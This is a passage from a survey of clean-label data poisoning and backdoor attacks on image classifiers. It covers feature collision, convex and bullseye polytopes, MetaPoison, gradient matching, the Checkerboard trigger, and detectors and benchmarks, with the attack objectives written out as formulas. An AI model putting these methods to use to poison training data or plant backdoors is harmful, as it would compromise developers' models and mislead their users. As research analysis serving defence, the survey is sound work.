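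Even with the cap, poison making up 20% of the training data raised the error of one method, LASSO, from 2% to 20%. The attack worked about as well when the attacker had similar data instead of the real training set. Xiao and colleagues did not compare true labels with false ones, so we can't tell from their results how much of this damage an attacker could do with true labels. But the choice of loss function clearly matters when judging a semi-optimal attack, and tests on support vector machines may make the attack look weaker than it would be against other methods.

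### Moving the input until the label is false

An attacker can move a correctly labelled point a long way if it starts with some weight. Suppose the attacker adds a second positive at 1, on the edge of the band, and moves it left. When the point is at p, the boundary is at (p − 1)/2, so the damage grows as the point moves. The same formula holds past 0, where the label becomes false. At −0.9, the point is identical to the false positive in the last row of the table, although the attacker never changed a label.

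If the attacker can start from points of either class and move them any distance, the best possible poison is the same for the optimal and semi-optimal attacks. The optimal attack can take a negative point and flip its label, while the semi-optimal attack can take a positive point and move it among the negatives. Because the attacks start from different places, a search by small steps may also finish in different places. When the semi-optimal attack does less damage under these conditions, the cause is the difficulty of the search. Keeping the original label restricts the attacker only if the perturbation is also limited or someone checks whether the label still fits.

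### Razmi and Xiong's experiments

Razmi and Xiong set no such limit. They trained machines to choose between two classes of image, using three collections. The pairs were 9 versus 8 and 4 versus 0 from the digits in MNIST, sandals versus sneakers and tops versus trousers from the small clothing pictures in Fashion-MNIST, and aeroplanes versus cars from the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10. The machines had linear boundaries for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and a curved boundary for CIFAR-10. Without poison, they classified between 88% and 99% of images correctly on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and 73% on CIFAR-10.

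The experiments simulated a service that collects data from its users and retrains at intervals. Each of the 60 rounds used 100 training images, 200 validation images and 200 test images. In every round, the attacker generated poisoned points and added them to the training images. Razmi and Xiong usually capped the poison at 10% of the clean data because they thought a larger share was unrealistic, but they went up to 30% on CIFAR-10 as a stress test.

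Razmi and Xiong compared four attacks: label flipping, the optimal attack, the semi-optimal attack, and an equal mixture of the three. The optimal attack was the strongest. With 10% poison, it cut the support vector machine's accuracy to 60%, when guessing between the two classes would give 50%. They plot the accuracy under the semi-optimal attack but don't state it in the text or say whether the attack did more damage than label flipping. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about how dangerous the semi-optimal attack is. They show that it is weaker than the optimal attack against this classifier and that most of its poisons are ineffective.

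Razmi and Xiong report that most of the semi-optimal points hardly moved, but they also saw drastic changes in the semi-optimal inputs. Both can be true if a minority of the points moved very far. That would also fit the example on the line, where a positive has to cross the boundary to do as much harm as a flipped negative does without moving.

### What the detector caught

The attacks were there to test a detector built on an auto-encoder, a neural network that compresses an input and then tries to rebuild it. If the network has learned mainly from normal images, it rebuilds strange ones badly, so a large reconstruction error suggests tampering. That alone can't expose a flipped label, which leaves the image intact. Razmi and Xiong therefore attached a small classifier that predicts the label from the compressed image, and they combined the two errors:

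$$E(x, y) = \gamma \, R(x) + (1 - \gamma)\, S(x, y)$$

R is the reconstruction error, S is the classifier's loss on the label that came with the image, and γ sets the balance between them. The chosen value, γ = 0.66, gives reconstruction about twice the influence of the label.

The defender has no guaranteed clean data, so the detector must learn from poisoned images. Razmi and Xiong therefore used two networks. They trained one fully for reconstruction and stopped training the other, which has the classifier attached, before it could memorise the poisons. A statistical clustering method then divides the images into low-error and high-error groups, so the defender does not have to guess how many poisons there are.

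On the digits 4 and 0, with ten poisons among the training images, the detector could find almost every poison from the label-flipping, optimal and mixed attacks with very few false alarms. It scored lower on the semi-optimal attack because the stuck points look like the clean images they were copied from. Missing those points did little harm, since the machine recovered almost all its original accuracy under every attack once the defender removed the suspicious images and retrained.

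Razmi and Xiong also tested the parts of the detector separately. Reconstruction error alone worked against the semi-optimal attack, worked less well against the optimal attack, and failed against label flipping. A defender could therefore find the damaging semi-optimal points from their unusual pixels, without looking at the labels. This is a serious weakness for an attack whose appeal is that its labels don't give it away.

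A more careful attacker might evade the detector by keeping the reconstruction error low while optimising the poison. Razmi and Xiong did not test this, and their attacker ignores the detector. They do cite an attack on other defences that places its poisons close together so that methods that look for isolated points miss them.

### Would a labeller keep the label?

Razmi and Xiong did not check with people whether the original labels still fit the altered images. The size of the changes is not enough to tell, because a digit can stay readable under heavy noise, while a few well-placed strokes can turn a 0 into an 8.

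In the example on the line, the most harmful poison in the table is a positive that the attacker slides to −0.9 with its old label still attached. It makes the machine misclassify 15.8% of inputs. If an honest labeller looks at the new position and calls it negative, the boundary moves to 0.05 instead, and the machine misclassifies only 0.8%. A labeller might also throw out an image that looks wrong. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of poisoning, says label flipping has the advantage of not introducing "strange-looking artifacts" that the victim might notice.

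In the 2012 experiments, optimisation made the false labels a little more believable, as with the 7 that came to resemble a 1. But a semi-optimal poison starts with a perfectly believable label, so changing the image cannot make the label more believable and may make it less so.

Researchers had already accounted for the labeller in their formulas by the time Razmi and Xiong named the attack. Xiao and colleagues note that if antivirus software labels the samples, the attacker has to build poison that the software will label as expected. In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) write that attackers typically don't control the labels, and their formulation makes the set of permitted changes depend on the label the attacker needs. But in their experiments on spam, malware and digits, they started by copying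 training points and changing the labels.

Users of the service that Razmi and Xiong imitate supply new images for each round, so an independent labeller would work from the altered versions. Their experiment better matches the case of a developer who reuses images that already have labels.

The same question applies to more recent work. *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2026) describes an attacker who takes a tenth of the benign training samples and pushes their most informative features towards the extreme values found in malicious ones, while keeping the label "benign". The model's accuracy on clean data barely changes, and the harm appears when it receives malicious samples with similarly altered features. Someone who judged the altered training samples by those features might well call them malicious. In federated learning,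 each participant normally trains on its own data and shares only model updates, so no outsider needs to see the samples. But an attacker with that much control over a participant's data may also be able to change the labels.

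## How the attacks on image classifiers work

In the experiments on support vector machines, a correctly labelled point did the most harm after the attacker had moved it so far that a labeller might reject its label. An attacker can avoid this problem when the target is a neural network, because an image's learned features can change a great deal while the picture looks the same to a person.

Most of the attacks in this section are targeted. The attacker cannot alter the target image later, so they have to make all their changes in the training data.

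### Feature collision

Shafahi and colleagues start from two images. The target t is the image that the attacker wants the model to misclassify. The base b is an ordinary image from the class that the attacker wants the model to assign to it. If f(x) stands for the learned features of an image x, the poison is

$$p = \arg\min_{x} \; \|f(x) - f(t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x - b\|^2$$

The term with f is small when the poison's learned features are close to the target's, and the term with β is small when its pixels are close to the base's. A larger β keeps the poison closer to the base. The attacker's program repeatedly takes a small step that brings the poison's features nearer the target's, then pulls its pixels part of the way back to the base. If the base is a picture of a dog, a labeller still sees a dog in the poison and labels it as one.

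As a toy example, suppose an image consists of two numbers and the network computes one learned feature, which is 10 times the second number. The base is (0, 0), the target is (5, 0.3) and β is 1, so the base has a feature of 0 and the target a feature of 3. The first number has no effect on the feature, so the poison keeps the base's value of 0. For the second number, v, the attacker minimises (10v − 3)² + v², which gives v = 30/101, or about 0.297. The poison (0, 0.297) is about 0.3 units from the base and 5 units from the target, but its feature is 2.97, close to the target's 3.

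The victim now retrains the last layer, which here only has to place a cut-off on the feature. Suppose the base class's clean training images have features of at most 1 and those of the target's class have features of at least 4. A cut-off halfway between them is at 2.5, which puts the target on the correct side. The poison adds a base-class example at 2.97, which moves the cut-off to about 3.49 and puts the target on the wrong side. Training has to fit the poison but not the target, which isn't in the training data.

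The attack can easily fail in this example. With β at 100, the poison stays closer to the base and its feature is only 1.5, so the cut-off moves to 2.75 and the target is safe. The target is also safe if the clean data include an image of the target's class with a feature of 3.01, because the cut-off then stops at 2.99.

Shafahi and colleagues first tested the attack on transfer learning, in which a developer reuses a network trained on other data. They took a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, and retrained only its last layer to distinguish dogs from fish. They ran the experiment 1,099 times, each with a different target and a single poison among 1,800 clean images. The attack succeeded every time. The model's accuracy on other images fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average, from 99.5%. The poison rotated the boundary between the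 two classes by an average of 23 degrees in the space of learned features.

An earlier attack on the same task had succeeded 57% of the time. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimated how a small change to a training image would affect the loss on a test image, without retraining the model:

$$-\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}})^{\top} \, H^{-1} \, \nabla_x \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

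Here z is the training image and z_test is the test image, each with its label. The right factor measures how each pixel of the training image affects the direction in which that image pushes the parameters. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and its inverse converts the push into a change in the trained parameters. The left factor converts that change into a change in the test loss.

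Koh and Liang used this estimate to alter one training image for each of 591 test images, which changed the model's answer on 335 of them. With two altered images per target they succeeded on 77%, and with ten on all but one. Their alterations were so small that the 8-bit pixel values stayed the same, so saving the results as ordinary image files would have erased the attack. Feature collision succeeded every time even when each pixel could change by at most 2 on the usual 0 to 255 scale, which is enough to survive saving.

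The dog-and-fish test favoured the attacker because the last layer had more adjustable weights (2,048) than training examples (1,801). With no duplicate images, the layer could therefore fit every example, including the poison. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect success rate isn't generally possible in transfer learning. If a company retrained the same layer on 100,000 images, the best overall fit might leave the poison misclassified.

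### Retraining every layer

A single poisoned image failed when Shafahi and colleagues retrained every layer of a smaller network on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten equal classes. The image, a frog, was meant to make the network classify a target aeroplane as a frog. Before retraining, the two images had almost the same learned features. Retraining corrected the flaw that the poison exploited by adjusting the early layers until the poisoned frog had a frog's features again. The target kept an aeroplane's features, and the last layer's boundary hardly moved.

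To keep the poison and the target together, Shafahi and colleagues blended a faint copy of the target into each base image before optimising it:

$$b \leftarrow \gamma\, t + (1 - \gamma)\, b$$

The opacity of this watermark, γ, was 20% or 30%, and the attack used many poisons made from different base images. To resist it, the network would have to learn features that distinguish the target from all of the poisons at once. It often failed, and retraining pulled the target into the base class along with the poisons.

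With 50 poisons, or 0.1% of the training set, the attack made the network classify a bird as a dog about 60% of the time. When the targets were aeroplanes and the poisons were frogs, it succeeded on 53% of randomly chosen targets and on 70% of the aeroplanes that the clean network had classified with the least confidence. The attack failed if the watermark, the varied base images or the optimisation was removed.

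The watermark weakens the claim that the label is clean. Shafahi and colleagues thought a labeller would almost certainly still call a frog with a 30% watermark a frog, but conceded that some of these images did not look clean. They also suggested a more natural watermark. An attacker who wants a face-recognition system to mistake Bob for Alice could contribute group photographs of Alice and Bob labelled "Alice".

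### Surrounding the target

Feature collision requires the attacker to know the victim's network, since different networks compute different features from the same image. An attacker without that knowledge can train surrogates for the network and make the poison's features match the target's in all of them. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* reports that this often fails, because a poison that matches the target in every surrogate may still not match it in the victim's network. Each poison also has to match hundreds or thousands of feature values in every surrogate, so the optimisation tends to add visible traces of the target to the image. In one example, almost a whole fish appeared in a picture of a hook.

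The paper's alternative, the convex polytope attack, surrounds the target with several poisons. Suppose the learned features are points on a plane, with the target at (0, 0) and two poisons labelled "ship" at (−2, 0) and (2, 0). No straight boundary can put both poisons on the ship side and leave the target on the other. A single poison at (0.1, 0) would be much closer to the target, but a boundary could pass between them. In general, a linear classifier that assigns all the poisons to one class must also assign every weighted average of them to that class. The attack therefore looks for poisons whose weighted average matches the target:

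$$\min_{\{x_j\},\{c_{ij}\}} \; \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\big\|\phi_i(t) - \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_{ij}\,\phi_i(x_j)\big\|^2}{\|\phi_i(t)\|^2}$$

Here φ_i gives the learned features in surrogate i, and x_1 to x_k are the poisons, each within a perturbation limit of its own base image. The weights c_ij can't be negative and must add up to 1 for each surrogate. They can differ between surrogates, so the target's position among the poisons can differ too.

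In the main test, the attacker altered five ship images among 500 training images to make a network classify a frog as a ship. The victim retrained only the last layer. Feature collision stayed below 50% success against all eight victim networks, while the convex polytope attack came close to 50% or exceeded it against most of them. When the victim retrained every layer, surrounding the target in the last layer's features almost never worked. Surrounding it in several layers at once raised the success rate above 60% against the designs the attacker had used as surrogates, but GoogLeNet, whose design is rather different, remained difficult to attack.

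Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, found a weakness in this objective. Its value reaches zero as soon as the target is anywhere among the poisons, so the optimisation tends to leave the target near the edge. In the example on the plane, a target at (1.9, 0) would satisfy the objective as well as one at (0, 0), though a small difference in the victim's features could put it outside. Bullseye polytope fixes every weight at 1/k, which draws the target towards the centre:

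$$\min_{\{x_j\}} \; \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\big\|\phi_i(t) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \phi_i(x_j)\big\|^2}{\|\phi_i(t)\|^2}$$

Fixing the weights also removes the slowest part of the computation, which cut the time for 4,000 rounds of optimisation from 1,002 minutes to 47. A somewhat slower version of the attack had an average success rate about 7 percentage points higher than the convex polytope attack when the victim retrained the last layer, and about 27 points higher when the victim retrained every layer. Aghakhani and colleagues also tried other fixed weights, but equal weights generally did best, which suggests that centring the target itself helps.

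In practice, a model will rarely receive the exact photograph the attacker had. Aghakhani and colleagues therefore aimed the poisons at the average features of several photographs of the same car. Using five views instead of one raised the success rate on angles the attacker had not used by more than 16 percentage points, to about 50%, still with only five poisons. However, the attacker in these tests knew what data the victim's original network was trained on. In a separate test with single targets, where the surrogates were trained on entirely different images, both polytope attacks succeeded only 20–25% of the time.

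### MetaPoison

The collision and polytope attacks rely on features that an already trained network computes. If the victim trains a network from scratch, starting from random parameters, those features don't exist yet and may turn out differently. These attacks also need poisons from the class that the attacker wants the model to assign. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, avoided both restrictions by returning to the two-level problem that defines poisoning in general:

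$$\min_{X_p} \; L_{\text{adv}}\big(x_t, y_{\text{adv}};\, \theta^*(X_p)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(X_p) \in \arg\min_{\theta} L_{\text{train}}\big(X_c \cup X_p, Y;\, \theta\big)$$

X_p is the set of poisoned images, X_c is the clean training set and Y contains the correct labels of both. The adversarial loss, L_adv, is low when the model classifies the target x_t as y_adv, the label the attacker chose.

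Instead of following a whole training run to solve this, MetaPoison looks only two training steps ahead. It starts with a partly trained surrogate, whose parameters are θ₀, and carries out the following updates:

$$\theta_1 = \theta_0 - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(\theta_0), \qquad \theta_2 = \theta_1 - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(\theta_1), \qquad X_p \leftarrow X_p - \eta\, \nabla_{X_p} L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_2)$$

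The first two updates imitate the victim's training on the poisoned data. The last one changes the poisoned pixels in the direction that would have brought the model closer to the wrong answer after those two updates. The step sizes are α and η.

Poison optimised against one surrogate tends to work only on that surrogate. Huang and colleagues therefore averaged the adversarial loss over 24 surrogates at different stages of training, and restarted each one from new random parameters when it finished training. The poison then had to work at any stage of training and from any initial parameters.

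MetaPoison was the first clean-label attack to succeed against deep networks trained from scratch. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, it worked 40–90% of the time, depending on the network and the pair of classes. Feature collision never succeeded in the same setting. MetaPoison also worked more than 15% of the time, with 0.5% of the data poisoned, on Cloud AutoML, a Google service that hid its network design and training method from users.

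MetaPoison can also make a model fail to recognise images from the poisoned class. Huang and colleagues imagine people who submit altered photographs of themselves to a face-identification system so that it won't recognise them later. They tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with a poison fraction of 10%, and it succeeded 100% of the time for birds and 95% for aeroplanes. Since each class makes up a tenth of CIFAR-10, this meant altering every training image of birds or of aeroplanes. That would be hard for most attackers, but it is more realistic for someone who supplies all the pictures of their own face.

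### Gradient matching

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Witches' Brew* that one MetaPoison attack takes as much computation as 8,893 ordinary passes through the training data. They estimated that poisoning ImageNet this way would take more than 500 days on a single graphics processor. Their own method, gradient matching, took less than four hours.

The method imitates the attack that would be simplest if the attacker controlled the labels, which is to add the target to the training set with the wrong label. (Adding the target without that control doesn't help, as Zheng and Li, in *First-Order Efficient General-Purpose Clean-Label Data Poisoning*, point out, because the victim will label it correctly.) During training, every example pushes the parameters in the direction that reduces its own loss, and the gradient gives that direction. A mislabelled target would push the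 parameters towards the wrong answer. Geiping and colleagues alter correctly labelled images until their combined push points the same way:

$$\min_{\Delta} \; 1 - \frac{\langle g_t,\, g_p \rangle}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_p\|}, \qquad g_t = \nabla_\theta L(x_t, y_{\text{adv}};\theta), \qquad g_p = \sum_{i=1}^{P} \nabla_\theta L(x_i + \Delta_i, y_i;\theta)$$

Here g_t is the gradient that the mislabelled target would produce, and g_p is the total gradient of the P poisoned images. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between them, so the objective is zero when the two gradients point in the same direction. The objective ignores the gradients' lengths, which vary greatly during training.

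Suppose a model has two parameters and the mislabelled target's gradient is (1, 2). Two poisons have gradients of (3, 1) and (−1, 3), each 45 degrees away from the target's. The poisons' gradients add up to (2, 4), which points in the same direction as the target's.

Geiping and colleagues prove that if the directions agree well enough and the training steps are small enough, each step the victim takes also reduces the attacker's loss. The proof requires agreement throughout the victim's training, but the attack matches the gradients at only one setting of the parameters, in a model that has already been trained. They therefore measured the agreement during training and found that it stayed positive throughout a run on poisoned data but soon became negative with clean data.

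This approach takes much less computation than MetaPoison because it needs only one trained surrogate and works only with the poisoned images. Geiping and colleagues compared it with earlier attacks on CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch, with 1% of the data poisoned. They implemented the feature-collision and bullseye objectives in their own software and ran MetaPoison in full.

| Attack | Success on a six-layer network (pixel changes up to 32) | Success on an 18-layer network (pixel changes up to 16) |
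|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 86% | 90% |
| Bullseye polytope | 79% | 4% |
| Feature collision | 53% | 1% |
| MetaPoison | 35% | 43% |

Each figure comes from only ten targets, so some are uncertain by more than 10 percentage points. That uncertainty is too small to explain the gap on the deeper network. Success rates were lower in a standardised benchmark that allowed smaller pixel changes.

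On ImageNet, gradient matching made a newly trained network misclassify its target 80% of the time with a poison fraction of 0.05% and pixel changes of at most 8. All of the poison comes from the class that the attacker wants the model to assign. ImageNet has 1,000 classes with about 1,300 images each, so 0.05% of the dataset is roughly half of that class. When a dataset has many classes, the poison fraction can therefore make an attack seem easier to carry out than it is.

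Zheng and Li developed another alternative to MetaPoison that needs less computation. Their method finds a small change to the model's parameters that would move the target towards the wrong label, then alters the poisons so that training on them pushes the parameters in that direction. On large networks it took about half as long as MetaPoison. It succeeded 97.8% of the time when the attacker knew the design of the victim's network, and more than 80% of the time otherwise.

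### Backdoors with correct labels

In the targeted attacks, the attacker must choose the victim image, or at least the object in it, before training. A backdoor removes that requirement, but the attacker needs access to the model's inputs after training.

In an ordinary backdoor attack, the attacker adds the trigger to images from various classes and relabels them all as one class. The false labels make these poisoned images easy to find. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry put 100 of them among 50,000 training images and ranked all the images by their loss under a classifier trained on a small clean set. The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisoned ones, whose labels were plainly wrong.

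Adding the trigger only to correctly labelled images hardly works. If every image with the trigger is a bird labelled "bird", the network can classify it by the bird, so training does little to make the network rely on the trigger. Turner and colleagues found that even with the trigger on a quarter of a class's images, the attack exceeded 50% success for only one of the ten classes.

They solved this by making the birds harder to recognise. One method uses an image generator to blend a bird slightly towards another class. The other makes the small change that most confuses a separately trained classifier:

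$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon} L(x', y, \theta)$$

The attacker adds the trigger afterwards and leaves the label as "bird". Because the bird is now hard to classify, the network learns to rely more on the trigger. Turner and colleagues also made the trigger fainter and repeated it in all four corners, so that it would survive random cropping or flipping during training.

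The trigger is still present in these training images, where a careful inspector might notice it. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* describes a hidden-trigger attack that uses feature collision to avoid this. The attacker slightly alters ordinary images of the chosen class until their learned features resemble those of images with the trigger. The network then learns to respond to the trigger even though it does not appear in the training images.

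According to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), clean-label backdoors had generally succeeded less often than backdoors with false labels, even with the extra poison they typically need. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) extends clean-label backdoors to training sets that include computer-generated pictures. Its attack puts the trigger into the compressed representation that the image generator Stable Diffusion turns into a picture, instead of adding it to the pixels.

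### Checkerboard

*Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) showed that a clean-label backdoor can work with very little poisoned data and no surrogate model. Its trigger comes from a formula, so the attacker can design it without optimising anything or seeing any training images.

They reasoned that the poisoned images have different contents but share the trigger, so a network should learn the trigger most easily if it stands out from the ways in which natural images vary. For a pattern δ added at strength α, they measure how far it stands out by

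$$\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\, \delta^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \delta$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix of natural images, which records how pixel values vary together. A pattern scores highly if natural images rarely vary in that way.

The attacker doesn't know Σ, so Yang and colleagues replace it with a general assumption that neighbouring pixels in natural images tend to be similar. They also use the same pattern g in all three colour channels. The attacker's problem then becomes

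$$\max_{-1 \le g_i \le 1} \; \lambda \sum_{(i,j)} (g_i - g_j)^2 + \beta \sum_i g_i^2$$

where the first sum runs over pairs of pixels that are next to each other horizontally or vertically, and λ and β are positive constants. In a square of four pixels there are four such pairs. A uniform pattern scores 0 on the first sum, stripes of +1 and −1 score 8, and a checkerboard scores 16 because every pair differs by 2. All three patterns score the same on the second sum. For an image of any size, the best pattern is a checkerboard that makes alternate pixels slightly lighter and darker.

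Yang and colleagues tested the trigger on four image collections, including CIFAR-100 (100 classes of small photographs), CelebA-8 (faces sorted into eight groups by make-up, smile and open mouth) and IN-100 (100 of the ImageNet classes). They changed each pixel by at most 16 on IN-100 and at most 10 on the others, both in training and when using the trigger.

| Collection | Poisoned images | Share of the training set | Share of the attacker's chosen class | Success rate |
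|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.04% | 0.4% | 95.72% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 0.1% | 10% | 96.39% |
| CelebA-8 | 20 | 0.01% | 0.04% | 100% |
| IN-100 | 520 | 0.4% | 40% | 83.76% |

On CIFAR-10, a single poisoned image was enough for 74% success. With the same 20 poisons and the same limit on pixel changes, none of the earlier attacks that Yang and colleagues tested exceeded 11%. The BAAT attack did better than Checkerboard on IN-100, at 93.40%, but it edits the images' content and alters them much more visibly. Most of the earlier attacks were designed for more poison, so these tests put them at a disadvantage.

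The formula shows which pattern stands out most under the assumption about neighbouring pixels, but it doesn't prove that a network will learn that pattern. Yang and colleagues therefore compared the formula's checkerboard with other patterns on CIFAR-10. Random noise succeeded less than 1% of the time, a checkerboard with two-pixel squares 34%, and stripes 58% or 84% depending on direction. A pattern calculated from the training images reached 93%, slightly below the formula's checkerboard, which requires no data.

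The attack's success depends on the network and the amount of poison. With 20 poisons on CIFAR-10, success was only 36% and 50% against two transformer networks. On IN-100, it fell from 84% to 59% when the attacker had 460 poisons instead of 520. Strongly blurring the inputs removes most of the fine checkerboard, which reduced success to almost nothing on CIFAR-10 and to about 10–13% on IN-100. However, an attacker who used larger squares and more poison could raise success back above 50% on both.

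An attacker using Checkerboard doesn't need to know the victim's model, but still has to alter images of the chosen class and add the trigger to later inputs. Because the pattern is faint, a labeller would probably give the altered images their original labels. An outsider would find it much harder to supply 40% of a class, as on IN-100. The pixel-by-pixel pattern must also reach the classifier intact, which is easier if the attacker uploads an image file than if the system takes the picture with its own camera.

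## Whether the attacks survive ordinary training and defences

Most of the success rates in the previous section come from the researchers who designed the attacks. Each group chose its own network, training method and limit on pixel changes, so the figures are hard to compare and may not hold for a model that a company would train. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) ran six attacks on image classifiers through the same tests, and most did far worse than in the original papers.

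### The 2021 benchmark

Schwarzschild and colleagues first recreated the original experiments as faithfully as they could, but ran 100 trials of each attack and picked the classes and images at random. The original tests of feature collision and the convex polytope attack used 30 and 50 trials, respectively, mostly on a single pair of classes. In the recreated tests, feature collision succeeded 92% of the time and the convex polytope attack 88%. The original pairs of classes gave lower rates, 80% and 83%, so the attacks' designers had not picked unusually easy pairs.

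The recreated experiments were still unrealistic. In the feature-collision test, the victim first trained a network on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, then trained it further on the same images with the poison mixed in. A real attacker would have to poison the dataset between the two rounds of training.

The standard test removes that overlap. For transfer learning, the victim takes a network trained on CIFAR-100 and trains only a new last layer on 2,500 images from CIFAR-10, of which 25 are poison. For training from scratch, the victim uses all 50,000 images, of which 500 are poison. The poison fraction is 1% in both cases, and the attacker may change each pixel by at most 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. The attacker prepares the poison on ResNet-18, an 18-layer network. The victim uses ResNet-18, MobileNetV2 or VGG11.

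| Attack | Transfer learning, network known to the attacker | Transfer learning, network unknown | From scratch, average of three networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Bullseye polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 26% |
| Label-consistent backdoor | 5% | 6.5% | 1% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% |

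(An appendix to the paper gives lower figures for some of the transfer-learning tests, such as 16% for feature collision when the attacker knows the network.)

Bullseye polytope depends heavily on the attacker knowing the feature extractor, the part of the network that the victim reuses. The attacker can sometimes get this knowledge easily, because many developers build on public networks. Gradient matching succeeded 45% of the time when the victim trained a ResNet-18, the same design the attacker had used, but only 25% of the time on MobileNetV2 and 8% on VGG11.

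The ranking changed on TinyImageNet, which has 100,000 small photographs in 200 classes. Against a network trained from scratch, bullseye polytope succeeded 44% of the time and gradient matching succeeded 32% of the time. Bullseye polytope had almost never worked against networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. The TinyImageNet test had only 25 trials, and the attacker knew the network's design.

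On CIFAR-10, a poison fraction of 1% means altering a tenth of one class. To see whether this was plausible, Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each CIFAR-10 class and counted how many of the first 100 results came from each source. The largest source for each class supplied between 5 and 14 of them. Someone who controlled that website might just reach a tenth of the class, but most website owners would fall well short.

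### Why the success rates fell

Schwarzschild and colleagues also changed the original-style experiments one condition at a time.

| Change to the original-style test | Feature collision | Convex polytope |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 88% |
| Network pre-trained with data augmentation and SGD | 51% | 12% or 19% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim's network | 4% | 88% (already used) |
| Pixel changes of at most 8 | 7% | 80% |
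| Network pre-trained on different data | 16% | 100% |
| Network design unknown to the attacker | 4% | 16% |
| Target image flipped left to right | 7% | 40% |

(The paper gives both figures for the convex polytope attack in the second row.)

Data augmentation randomly flips and crops the training images so that the network learns from more varied pictures. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard way to train image networks. The network on which feature collision scored 92% classified only 74% of clean test images correctly, and augmentation and SGD raised that accuracy to 86%. Developers use both because they improve accuracy, so they get some protection even when they aren't trying to defend against poisoning.

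Augmentation also cut the label-consistent backdoor's success rate from 86% to 1%. However, Schwarzschild and colleagues put the trigger in only one corner of each image. Turner and colleagues had used all four corners to guard against augmentation, so a careful attacker could probably succeed more than 1% of the time.

Dataset size affects how often the attacks succeed, even when the poison fraction stays at 1%. As the training set grew from 500 images to 50,000, the success rate of the convex polytope attack fell from 100% to 26%, while that of feature collision rose from 46% to 78% and that of the label-consistent backdoor from 6% to 92%. A success rate measured on one dataset is therefore a poor guide to the rate on a dataset of a different size, even at the same poison fraction.

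### Poison that looks wrong

Some of the poison presented as clean-label was visibly distorted. The original feature-collision attack sets no firm limit on pixel changes, and in one example it made a cat unrecognisable. The convex polytope attack allowed changes of up to 25.5, which covered an aeroplane in noise. A labeller who saw such images might reject or relabel them, and the attacker would lose the poison. When Schwarzschild and colleagues limited the changes to 8, feature collision's success rate dropped to 7%, so its original success had depended on visible distortions. The convex polytope attack still reached 80%.

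Smaller changes are likely to get past people. In *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022), people searched contaminated datasets for poison. They were good at spotting changed labels but did little better than chance when only the inputs had been altered. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 48 professional annotators in the *META-SIFT* study missed over 86% of this input-only poison. Those annotators knew they were looking for tampering, so a labeller who only has to name the object in a picture has less reason to notice a slight change.

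### Stronger attacks and later tests

Researchers who consider the attacks important have replied that the benchmark is not conclusive. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) points out that the attacks still succeed in many scenarios and that stronger ones may follow. Schwarzschild and colleagues had themselves concluded that many of the attacks posed no practical threat but that some recent ones were concerning.

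Stronger attacks followed. Gradient matching aligns the directions of two gradients but not their lengths. *Can Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks Generalize?* (Chen, Dutta and colleagues, 2024) matches both by multiplying a measure of the difference in direction by the squared distance between the gradients. On the 2021 from-scratch test, with four surrogate models, this attack succeeded 61% of the time on ResNet-18, 57% on MobileNetV2 and 19% on VGG11. The average was 46%, compared with 33% for ordinary gradient matching, also with four surrogates.

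Recent tests have also found gradient matching more effective than the benchmark did. Han and colleagues used 500 poisons against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with the usual augmentation. The attacker knew the network's design and the training method, and the attack worked in 75% of trials with pixel changes of up to 8 and in 95% with changes of up to 16. With only 20 trials per setting, these figures are uncertain by up to about 10 percentage points, which is too little to explain the gap from the 45% success rate on ResNet-18 in 2021. In the same study, feature collision worked in only 15% of trials with changes of up to 8, even though its attacker knew the feature extractor.

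Averages like these hide large differences between targets. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, used gradient matching to try to have each of 100 aeroplane photographs misclassified as each of the nine other classes. With 1% poison and eight trials per attack, the average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the attacks succeeded in every trial and 17% succeeded in less than 40% of trials.

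Xu and colleagues could partly predict which target images would be harder to attack. They trained 100 networks on clean data and recorded how often the networks classified each test image correctly during training. The attack succeeded 47% of the time against the 50 aeroplane images that the networks recognised most reliably, and 94% of the time against the 50 they recognised least reliably. The gap was wider on VGG-13, a different network, where the attack succeeded 9% or 22% of the time against reliably recognised images, depending on the label the attacker wanted, and every time against the least reliably recognised ones.

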